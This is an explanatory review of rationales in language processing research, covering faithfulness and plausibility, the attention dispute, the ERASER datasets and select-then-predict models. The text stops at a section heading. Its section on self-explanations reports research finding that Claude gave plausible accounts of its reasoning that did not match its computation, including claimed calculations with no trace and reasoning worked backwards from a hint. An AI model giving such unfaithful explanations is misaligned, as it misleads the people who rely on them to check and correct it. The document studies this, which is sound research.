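# Extractive and free-text rationales in language processing research, and what they teach about judging language models' self-explanations

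## What is a rationale, and when does it explain a model?

In natural language processing, a rationale is a justification that accompanies a model's output. It can be extractive, consisting of words picked from the input, or free-text, consisting of ordinary sentences that need not repeat the input. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to 2007, when researchers used human rationales mainly to make a text classifier more accurate. Explanation became the aim later, as neural networks replaced rules and decision trees that people could read.

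*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) illustrates extractive rationales with a beer review. The reviewer gives the beer five stars for "Look" and four for "Smell", and a model has to predict these ratings from the text. To justify the five stars for look, the model should select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and leave out the remarks about caramel in the aroma. The model predicts from the selected words alone. Lei and colleagues wanted the selection to be short, coherent and sufficient, meaning that it leads to nearly the same rating as the whole review.

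CoS-E is a collection of free-text rationales that Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) gathered from crowd workers for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. One question asks, "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" and offers the answers "have fun," "tasty" and "indigestion." The written rationale for "have fun" is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Words selected from the question could not provide the same justification, because the question doesn't state that people enjoy eating with friends. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use this example to argue that extractive rationales are inadequate when the answer depends on knowledge from outside the text.

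### Classifiers, attribution and attention

Much of the early research concerned text classifiers. A text classifier learns from labeled texts to assign a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A neural classifier turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), transforms and combines the vectors in several layers, and outputs a probability for each label. The most probable label is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence. Multiple-choice questions work the same way, with the answer choices as labels. The gold label is the one that people marked as correct. A rationale for a model's output has to account for the label that the model predicted, even when the gold label is different.

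One way to obtain an extractive rationale is feature attribution, which gives each word in the input a score for its contribution to the output. The highest-scoring words then serve as the rationale. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several families of methods:

- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a word and measure the change in the output. If confidence in "positive" drops from 0.95 to 0.70 when "delicious" disappears, the word scores 0.25.
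- Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change if the word's vector changed slightly.
- Surrogate methods, of which LIME is the best known, fit a simple model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one input, and take the scores from the simple model.
- Shapley methods, borrowed from game theory, average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. The cost grows exponentially with the number of words, as Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, point out, so in practice researchers estimate it.

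Scores for single words also miss effects that depend on several words together. In Sun's fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and a separate score for each occurrence does not record the match.

Attention weights seemed to offer attribution with no extra computation, since many neural models compute them anyway. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) describes the mechanism. For each position t in the text, the model computes a non-negative weight α_t, and the weights sum to 1. The model then predicts the label from the weighted sum h = Σ α_t h_t, where h_t is the vector at position t. A weight of 0.6 on one word therefore looks like a measure of how much that word mattered. But in most such models, earlier layers have already mixed information from the surrounding words into h_t, so the weight applies to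 that information as well as to the word itself.

### What researchers wanted rationales for

Lei and colleagues motivate rationales with the example of medicine, where a prediction may decide a patient's treatment and a doctor needs to check what it is based on. Gurrapu and colleagues add finance and law, and argue that a physician who follows a recommendation without understanding the system can do more harm than good. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith list debugging, safety checks before deployment and the discovery of unintended biases as uses. A company might want to know whether its hiring classifier uses an applicant's sex. A rationale helps with that only if it includes the words that indicate sex whenever the classifier relied on them.

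Increasing trust is a different goal from debugging, because a rationale can increase trust whether or not it is true of the model. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) cite studies with human participants in which rationales produced after the fact increased people's trust in a system. An engineer who debugs with a false rationale, however, will look for the problem in the wrong place.

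### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish a rationale's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) includes an example of a plausible explanation that is false of the model. Asked how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Anthropic's language model Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They found that one path estimated the rough size of the sum, another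 determined its last digit, and the model combined the two to get the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do sums without such help. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the model may also use other steps that the method missed.

If a classifier mislabels a review because of an irrelevant word, a rationale that points to that word is faithful, even if it looks odd. Serrano and Smith count such a model as interpretable despite its wrong answer.

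Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a rationale, and assumes the rationale is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of a rationale's quality. People cannot tell whether a rationale is faithful by looking at it, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. Comparing rationales with human-provided gold labels has a similar problem, because it relies on people's views of what the model should do, and a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

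Even if people make better decisions with rationales, the rationales may not explain the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing, so they accept the correct predictions more often and do better at their task. But the highlighting is completely unfaithful, because by design it has nothing to do with how the model reached its decisions.

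### Three assumptions behind the tests

A test that doesn't use human judgement needs some other premise to connect what researchers can observe to the model's hidden reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such premises in the literature, mostly unstated.

The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different rationales for two models that always make the same predictions, and that a rationale should lead to the same decisions as the model it explains. If the rationale is itself a small program, such as a list of rules, researchers can count how often it reproduces the model's decisions. Otherwise, a person can read the input and the rationale and try to guess the model's output. The assumption is doubtful as a claim about models in general, because different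 reasoning can produce the same answer, as when a pupil who carries the 1 in the sum above also gets 95.

According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If changing an unimportant word in a review doesn't change the predicted label, the rationale should also stay much the same. A method whose rationale moves to another part of the text fails this test. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the test better for refuting a method than for confirming one. One bad pair of inputs is enough to refute a method, while confirming it would require checking an enormous number of pairs.

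Heat maps, which colour each word by its score, depend on the *linearity assumption* that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Erasure tests rely on the same assumption. A researcher deletes the highlighted words and expects the decision to change, or deletes the others and expects it to stay the same. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively, measure how far these expectations are met. The independence claim is plainly too strong for language, where "not" reverses whatever "good" contributes, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that they do not necessarily endorse the assumption.

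### The dispute over attention

These premises shaped a 2019 dispute over attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. In recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, they found that neither held consistently. One model attended mainly to "waste" in a negative film review, but Jain and Wallace could shift the attention to "was" and leave the output at 0.01, and the two words cannot both be responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the experiment had separated the weights from the part of the model that computes them, and had done so separately for each text, which makes alternatives too easy to find. They also argued that attention can be one explanation among several. They then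 successfully trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to other words, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. But when they used the resulting weights to guide a simpler model on film reviews, it scored 0.700 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, against 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights on every word. The original weights evidently held some information about which words matter.

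Serrano and Smith, working independently, reached an intermediate conclusion. They removed items from the attention layer one at a time until the model's decision changed. Removing items in order of attention weight often changed the decision sooner than removing them at random, but for ten of sixteen models, a gradient-based order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants the explanation to be plausible or faithful. The sceptics have the stronger case on faithfulness, at least in that nobody should take an attention heat map as proof. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention weights as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must then test by disabling parts of the model and observing the effect.

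### Faithful to what degree?

Jacovi and Goldberg saw a pattern in such disputes. Someone proposes a method, someone else finds a case where it fails, and the method is judged unfaithful. They expected this to continue indefinitely, because a rationale approximates the model's reasoning by leaving things out, and so must differ from it on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. A method might work well for film reviews and badly for question answering, or it might be reliable only on one region of inputs, or even on a single input. They left how to measure this as an open challenge to the field.

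*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a graded result of this kind for large language models. The experiment adapts an older test in which a person guesses a model's output, but it uses other language models as the guessers. Explanations from the model under study raised the guessers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong guesses. A yes-or-no verdict would have left out either the third that the explanations corrected or the two thirds that they did not. Whether correcting a third is enough depends on the use, and it probably would not satisfy the judge.

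### When the model explains itself

The explanations in that experiment are self-explanations, meaning rationales that a large language model gives for its own answer. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on what it has already written, so a chain of thought can influence the answer but an explanation written afterwards cannot.

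A chain of thought can influence a model's answer, but it may not have done so in a given case. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found evidence inside the model of the intermediate step in its written reasoning. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation of which they could find no trace. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. In 2020, Narang and colleagues had warned that a much smaller model, which wrote labels and rationales together, might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" (quoted in Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith).

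The older tests may not work for self-explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that all three assumptions behind those tests fail for large language models. The same model can give different answers, with different explanations, to the same input on different runs. A missing comma can change an answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. And a model may still predict a review's sentiment after researchers have deleted every sentiment word, because it can rely on what it learned in training.

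Some of these objections are more serious than others. Researchers can handle variation between runs by running the model more times and comparing how often each answer occurs. Sensitivity to commas is a harder problem, because it means that any edit to the input may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the words under test. If a self-explanation cites certain words and the answer stays the same after researchers delete them, that is evidence against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. But deleting words also makes the text unnatural, and a model may react to the gaps, for example by refusing to answer.

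## Where do human rationales come from, and what are they evidence of?

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, started from 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, with labels based on the reviewers' own ratings. One of the three researchers then went through 1,800 of the reviews and marked the phrases that justified each label, averaging 8.55 per review. Under the annotation guidelines, annotators marked words that "would tell someone to see the movie", such as "you will enjoy the hell out of American Pie", or words that would put someone off. They did not have to mark everything and could skim plot summaries.

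The classifier was a support vector machine, which here learned a weight for each word in the vocabulary and scored a review by adding up the weights of the words in it. If x_i records which words occur in review i and w holds the weights, the score is w · x_i, and a positive score means a positive review. For each marked phrase j, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast example v_ij, a copy of the review without that phrase. For positive reviews, training then added the constraint

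w · x_i − w · v_ij ≥ μ

so that the score had to fall by at least a margin μ when the phrase disappeared. For negative reviews it had to rise by as much. The classifier could violate a constraint at a cost, since some marks would be poor. A label alone leaves open which of several hundred words deserve the credit for it, and the marks narrow the choice.

With 1,600 training reviews, the marks raised accuracy on new reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%. In a timing study, three of four annotators took roughly twice as long to label and mark a review as to only label it, and the fourth took more than four times as long. At twice the time per review, labelling and marking 800 reviews takes about as long as only labelling 1,600, and it produced a more accurate classifier (89.3% against 88.5%).

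The four annotators in the timing study differed in what they marked. The most sparing marked about five phrases per review and the most thorough about eleven. The thorough annotator's marks overlapped with 80% of the sparing annotator's, but the sparing annotator's overlapped with only 40% of the thorough one's. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another marked part of the same text as a reason to call the review negative.

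Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, therefore treated the marks as noisy evidence. Their model has word weights θ, which determine the label, and a second set of parameters φ, which describe an annotator's habits, such as how long the marked phrases are and whether they stop at punctuation. Training looks for values that make both the labels and the marks probable:

p(label | review, θ) × p(marks | review, label, θ, φ)

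Annotators are more likely to mark a word with a large weight in θ, so their marks are evidence about θ, while φ accounts for words they included only to finish a phrase. With 100 training reviews, accuracy rose from 70–73% to 74–77%, depending on the annotator. A φ fitted to one person predicted that person's marks at least as well as a φ fitted to anyone else, so the marks are also partly evidence about the person who made them.

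### Seven datasets in one benchmark

By 2019 many such collections existed, with different formats and measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) converted seven of them, all containing extractive rationales, to a common format so that researchers could compare methods.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average document length (tokens) | All evidence marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
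| Evidence Inference | Decide from a clinical trial report whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 7,958 | 4,761 | For part of the validation and test data |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 6,363 | 3,583 | For part of the test set |
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 1,600 | 774 | For the test set |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 97,957 | 327 | More or less |
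| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct | 24,029 | 303 | More or less |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 8,733 | 28 | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Decide how one sentence relates to another | 549,309 | 16 | More or less |

A token is a word or punctuation mark. The last column matters because people who mark enough evidence to justify a label usually leave a lot of other evidence unmarked. The original marks in Movie Reviews cover 7–9% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues paid annotators to mark all the evidence, the share rose to 19% in a sample of 50 reviews. In Evidence Inference, it rose from about 1.4% to 4.5%. Only one annotator, a medical professional, read each Evidence Inference article, which took 31 minutes and cost $13. If a model selects good evidence that the original annotators had no reason to mark,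 a comparison with their marks will count it as an error.

### Highlights and sentences in e-SNLI and CoS-E

Two of the datasets also have free-text rationales, which ERASER leaves out. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. A pair is labelled entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. Crowd workers saw the pair with its label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words and add others. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", one worker explained the contradiction by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

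The highlighting rules depended on the label. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment, and at least one in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues added this restriction to keep workers from confusing the two sentences, but it means that the highlights on neutral pairs partly reflect the rule. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis describes him running on the sidewalk. The highlight, "man running on the sidewalk", doesn't justify the label by itself, because the label also depends on the premise not mentioning running.

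In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) conclude that highlighting cannot justify a neutral label. They make the same point about online comments labelled as free of personal attacks, because an absence cannot be highlighted. They also dispute the claim in ERASER that e-SNLI marks more or less all the evidence. The dataset's annotation rules support them, since workers could not mark the premise of a neutral pair and needed to mark only one piece of evidence for a neutral or contradictory pair.

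Camburu and colleagues checked the written explanations more closely than most researchers did. They had workers rewrite the 11% that resembled empty templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". They also graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found 9.62% wrong overall. The error rate was 19.55% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

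CoS-E had fewer checks. Rajani and colleagues showed each question and its correct answer to one worker and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", although no model had predicted anything. The worker had to highlight at least one word in the question and write an explanation of at least four words. In version 1.11, 529 of the 10,962 questions have the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys", probably all written by a single annotator. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that some researchers consider the dataset unusable.

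*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites further evidence against CoS-E. Narang and colleagues wrote new explanations for some of the questions and found that they shared very few word sequences with the originals, as measured by BLEU. This is weak evidence, because good explanations can differ in wording. On e-SNLI, the third worker's explanation scored only 22.51 out of 100 against the other two, so Camburu and colleagues judged BLEU unreliable. The same 2023 paper also reports that people preferred the explanations in ECQA, a later collection for the same questions, which is stronger evidence.

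Even careful explanations are rarely proofs. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021) examined human explanations from several datasets and classified 20.42% as valid arguments with no redundant parts. Everyday explanations leave out whatever the reader can supply, so this standard is harsh for them. But in another 20.47%, no obvious premise would have completed the argument.

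In both e-SNLI and CoS-E, workers justified a label that someone else had chosen. If a worker doubted the label, Wiegreffe and Marasović warn, the explanation may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They recommend having the same person choose and explain the label, or at least asking explainers whether they agree with it. Knowing the label also affects what people write. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that about 85% of CoS-E explanations and 97% of e-SNLI explanations reveal the label without the input.

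### How far annotators agree

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement on highlights, because most words in a text are unmarked. Suppose that two people each mark ten words of a 100-word review and have eight in common. They agree on 96 words, the eight that both marked and the 88 that neither did. But if each had marked ten words at random, they would still agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

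κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. DeYoung and colleagues report 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E, 0.71 for Movie Reviews, 0.73 for MultiRC, 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.85 for FEVER. They have no figure for Evidence Inference, where each article had a single annotator.

DeYoung and colleagues call this substantial agreement or better, but the figures probably overstate how well the annotators agree. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, they compare each annotator's marks with a majority vote that includes those same marks. Each film review has two annotators, so the majority vote contains only words that both marked. Each annotator therefore recovers almost all of it (recall is 0.989), even though about 30% of the words that each one marked fall outside it. For the other three datasets, members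 of the research team marked a sample and compared their marks with the existing rationales. The FEVER figure, which is the highest, is based on 24 documents.

### Scoring a model's rationale against people's

ERASER has three measures of agreement between a model's rationale and the human one. One of them, token F1, compares individual words. Precision P is the share of the words selected by the model that people also marked, recall R is the share of the words marked by people that the model also selected, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

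Overlap F1 compares whole phrases. It divides the number of words that two phrases share by the number of words that appear in either, and counts a match if the result exceeds 0.5. If people marked a ten-word phrase and the model's ten-word phrase starts two words later, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67, and the phrases match. If it starts five words later, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33, and the phrases don't match, although token F1 is still 0.5.

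ERASER evaluates the word scores of feature attribution methods by the area under the precision-recall curve. The calculation lowers a cutoff step by step, treats all words above it as the rationale, and plots precision against recall at each step. The area is 1 if every word people marked scores higher than every word they left unmarked.

These measures assess only plausibility, because agreement with people does not test faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. Every model's rationales are compared with the same human annotations, even if the model has learned something no annotator would mark. Camburu and colleagues cite the finding that a classifier can label 67% of SNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, partly because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions. A faithful rationale that pointed to "sleeping" would score lower wherever the annotators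 had marked something else.

ERASER's own results show that choosing a method by its agreement with people can favor one that scores worse on faithfulness. On Movie Reviews, attention weights agreed with people much better than LIME did, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 and 0.280. Random scores reached 0.259. But LIME did better than attention on both of ERASER's faithfulness scores.

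### Do human rationales make models better?

Human rationales might still help train a model, whether or not they describe how it reasons. The early gains came from small datasets and simple classifiers, and they may not have depended on human judgement. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that rationales produced by a program helped just as much as human ones. Free-text rationales gave smaller gains. For example, when Rajani and colleagues trained a classifier with CoS-E explanations, its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.5%.

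Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, ran a much larger test on cancer pathology reports. The model had to identify where in the body the cancer started, from 69 possible sites. It trained on 87,252 reports, for which specialists had highlighted 96,679 rationales. The rationales averaged 14 words each, in reports of almost 600 words. The researchers added each rationale to the training data as a separate short text. In a control experiment, they added 96,679 more labelled reports instead.

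| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, model with phrase-level attention |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports and rationales | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Reports and more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

Metzner and colleagues recommend spending annotators' time on new reports if accuracy is the aim. Their control somewhat understates the value of rationales, because it matches the number of items rather than the hours of work. A specialist who has already read a report to label it can highlight a phrase quickly, and they agree that collecting labels and rationales together gives the most benefit for the effort. But rationales improved the basic model so little that even a small amount of extra work is hard to justify.

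Another of their experiments suggests why. The basic model reached 88.1% when trained on the complements (the reports with the highlighted words removed), but 80.1% when trained on the rationales alone. The rest of a pathology report evidently contains most of what a model needs to identify the site, including things a specialist wouldn't think to highlight. In the 2007 experiments, by contrast, removing the marked phrases from the training reviews made the classifier significantly worse, so those phrases contained evidence that was harder to replace. The studies also used rationales differently. Zaidan and colleagues used them to show the classifier what a review would lack without a phrase, whereas the pathology model trained on the rationales themselves, and a 14-word fragment is an odd training example for a model that must read whole reports.

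Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, kept the texts whole and trained the model's attention instead. They added a penalty that grows as the attention weights in the last layer depart from the human marks:

total loss = loss on the label + loss on the attention

They tried this with four small language models, of 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of six datasets. Average F1 on the labels improved on six to eight of the 14, depending on the model, which is close to what chance would give. The marks helped most when BERT, a widely used model from 2018, had to recognise arguments about topics absent from its training data. They raised its F1 by 14% there, but by only 1% on familiar topics. Two of the other three models did not benefit on unfamiliar topics, although rationales could plausibly help there by directing a model away from words specific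 to one topic.

Kamp and colleagues did not find that the most informative rationales, judged by sufficiency, helped most, though they had also expected this. BERT and GPT-Neo, another of the models, were more often correct on texts where removing the words around the rationale most reduced confidence in the gold label. This is partly arithmetic, because confidence can only fall far if it starts high. Metzner and colleagues also got inconsistent results when they tried discarding rationales with poor sufficiency before training.

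In one comparison on a hate speech dataset with several annotators per text, Kamp and colleagues used either every word that any annotator had marked or only the words that all of them had marked. The larger set mostly gave better results, so the words annotators disagreed on held useful information that a strict consensus would discard.

Researchers can put rationales into a large language model's prompt without changing its weights. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave four models a few worked examples before each question, with and without explanations, on six benchmarks. They took the examples from questions the model had previously got wrong. The explanations came from people, the model itself or another language model. Human explanations were available for two of the benchmarks, e-SNLI and ECQA, so the tests with human explanations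 reuse those older collections.

On classification tasks, explanations often improved accuracy, and those from another language model were competitive with human ones. The effects on mathematics problems were less consistent. As in 2010, people's explanations had no clear advantage over generated ones. The explanations from all three sources were for the correct answer, because Dhaini and colleagues had the model rewrite its explanations for the questions it had got wrong. They also swapped explanations at random between examples, so each one justified some other answer. The prompts were partly robust to this, which suggests that an explanation's content accounts for only some of the benefit.

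## How can a model be made to predict only from the words it shows?

Human rationales are expensive to collect, and a model whose rationales match them may still have based its prediction on other words. Lei and colleagues instead split the model into two parts. A selector (which they call the generator) reads the whole review and picks words, and a predictor (the encoder) predicts the rating from only those words. They trained the model on reviews and star ratings, without any marked rationales.

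### The selector, the predictor and the loss

For a review with words x_1 to x_l, the selector computes the probability of keeping each word, taking into account the words on both sides. It then uses that probability to randomly set z_t to 1, which keeps word t, or 0, which drops it. In the simpler version the draws are independent, so the probability of a whole selection z is the product of the probabilities of the individual draws. In the recurrent version each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to keep a phrase together.

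The predictor turns the kept words into a rating ŷ between 0 and 1. If y is the reviewer's own rating on the same scale, the cost of a selection is

cost(z) = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the prediction error. The second grows with the number of kept words, and the third with the number of places where the selection starts or stops. Without the two penalties, the selector could keep the entire review.

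For example, the six-word review "pretty amber colour but dull smell" might come with five stars for look, so that y = 1. In this example, λ₁ is 0.01 and λ₂ is 0.02. (Lei and colleagues also made λ₂ twice λ₁, but both were much smaller.) If selection A keeps "pretty amber colour" and the predictor outputs 0.9, the cost is 0.01 for the error, 0.03 for three words and 0.02 for one break, or 0.06 in total. Selection B keeps fewer words, only "amber" and "dull", but if the predictor then outputs 0.5, the cost is 0.25 for the error, 0.02 for two words and 0.08 for four breaks, or 0.35 in total.

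### Training through a choice

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. A choice between keeping and dropping a word gives no useful gradient. If the selector's score for "amber" rises a little, the model still keeps "amber" and the loss stays the same, so the gradient doesn't show whether to raise or lower the score.

The average cost over all possible selections does have a gradient, because the probability of each selection changes smoothly. But six words already allow 64 selections, and the average beer review, at 145 words, allows more than 10^43. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient by sampling, with a method from 1992 called REINFORCE. Writing θ for the selector's parameters, and using the fact that ∂p/∂θ = p × ∂log p/∂θ, they get

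∂/∂θ Σ_z p(z|x) cost(z) = Σ_z p(z|x) cost(z) ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ

The right-hand side is an average over selections, so a few random selections are enough to estimate it. The loss appears only as a multiplier, so the method doesn't require differentiating it with respect to the selections.

Suppose that the selector starts by giving every word in the toy review a probability of 0.5. If a logistic function turns scores into probabilities, the derivative of log p with respect to a word's score is z_t − 0.5. A training step with step size 1 then changes the score by −cost × (z_t − 0.5). Sampling A and B once each gives these changes:

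| Word | From A (cost 0.06) | From B (cost 0.35) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretty | −0.030 | +0.175 | +0.145 |
| amber | −0.030 | −0.175 | −0.205 |
| colour | −0.030 | +0.175 | +0.145 |
| but | +0.030 | +0.175 | +0.205 |
| dull | +0.030 | −0.175 | −0.145 |
| smell | +0.030 | +0.175 | +0.205 |

The scores of "pretty" and "colour" rise and that of "dull" falls, as they should. But "amber" falls only because both samples happened to keep it, and "but" and "smell" rise because both happened to drop them. Over many samples these accidents cancel out, and a word's score rises if selections that keep it have a lower loss on average than selections that drop it. With few samples the estimate is noisy. A common remedy is to subtract the average loss from each sample's loss. Here, that would leave the scores of "amber", "but" and "smell" unchanged. Lei and colleagues mention such techniques as a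 possible improvement.

### Beer reviews and the ERASER datasets

Lei and colleagues tested the selections on 994 beer reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it describes. They measured precision, the share of selected words that lie in sentences about the right aspect. The recurrent model reached 96.3% for look, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate (the feel of the beer in the mouth), while keeping 14%, 7% and 7% of the text. Selecting the words with the highest attention weights gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% for selections of about the same length. The recurrent model's rating error was close to that of a network that read the full reviews.

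The measure is lenient, since it counts even "the" as correct if the word is in the right sentence. The choice of training data also helped. Reviewers who like a beer's look tend to like its smell, and the ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. A model could therefore predict the rating for look from remarks about smell. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen so that the ratings were less correlated. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating remained above 50%.

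The same design did much worse when DeYoung and colleagues ran it on the seven ERASER datasets. They trained one version on the labels alone and another on both the labels and human rationales. The overlap in the table is token F1 against the human rationales. The prediction score is accuracy for CoS-E and macro F1 (the average of each label's F1 score) for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Overlap, labels only | Overlap, with human rationales | Prediction, labels only | Prediction, with human rationales |
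|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| BoolQ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.380 | 0.381 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.920 | 0.914 |
| FEVER | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| MultiRC | 0.000 | 0.456 | 0.648 | 0.655 |
| CoS-E | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.476 | 0.477 |
| e-SNLI | 0.379 | 0.692 | 0.903 | 0.917 |

When the model was trained on labels alone, its rationales had no overlap with the human ones on five of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues attribute this to a breakdown of REINFORCE training on MultiRC and CoS-E, and don't explain the other three. In all five cases, the selector must have kept either nothing or only words that people hadn't marked. It can't have kept the whole text, since that includes the marked words.

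On FEVER, the prediction score was 0.718 with no overlap and 0.719 with some, so someone monitoring only the predictions would not have noticed that the rationales had become useless.

### Masks that let gradients through

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoid REINFORCE by replacing the keep-or-drop draw with a number that varies smoothly. For each word the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. The model draws u at random between 0 and 1 and computes

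k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

The value k lies strictly between 0 and 1. Stretching the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, makes some of the values exactly 0 or 1. With a = b = 0.5, for example, a u of 0.1 gives z = 0, a u of 0.5 gives about 0.58, and a u of 0.9 gives 1. All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on the selector. For a given u, z changes smoothly with a and b while it is between 0 and 1, so the gradient can pass from the predictor back to the selector.

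The expected number of kept words also has an exact formula. Bastings and colleagues use it to set a target share of the text to keep, and training adjusts the penalty weight until the model meets that target. On the beer reviews, precision rose to 98.1% with 13% of the text kept, 96.8% with 7%, and 89.8% with 7%. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, the model scored 45.8% using about 40% of the words, compared with 47.4% for a network that read everything and 42.2% for a REINFORCE model.

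The drawback is that a word can be partly included. A word with z = 0.58 reaches the predictor with its vector scaled to 58%, but a reader who sees it highlighted cannot tell it from a word whose vector was left unscaled. Bastings and colleagues count every word with z above zero as selected, so words outside the rationale still contribute nothing.

Even with a better gradient, the selector gets no information about which words it missed. Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration*, give a legal example in which the selector left out "he stole a VIVO X9" and the predictor gave theft a low probability. The error showed only that the selection as a whole was poor. They therefore train a second network on the full text and push it and the select-then-predict model to produce similar internal vectors. A difference between the vectors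 indicates that the selector has left something out or kept too much.

### Setting the length of a rationale

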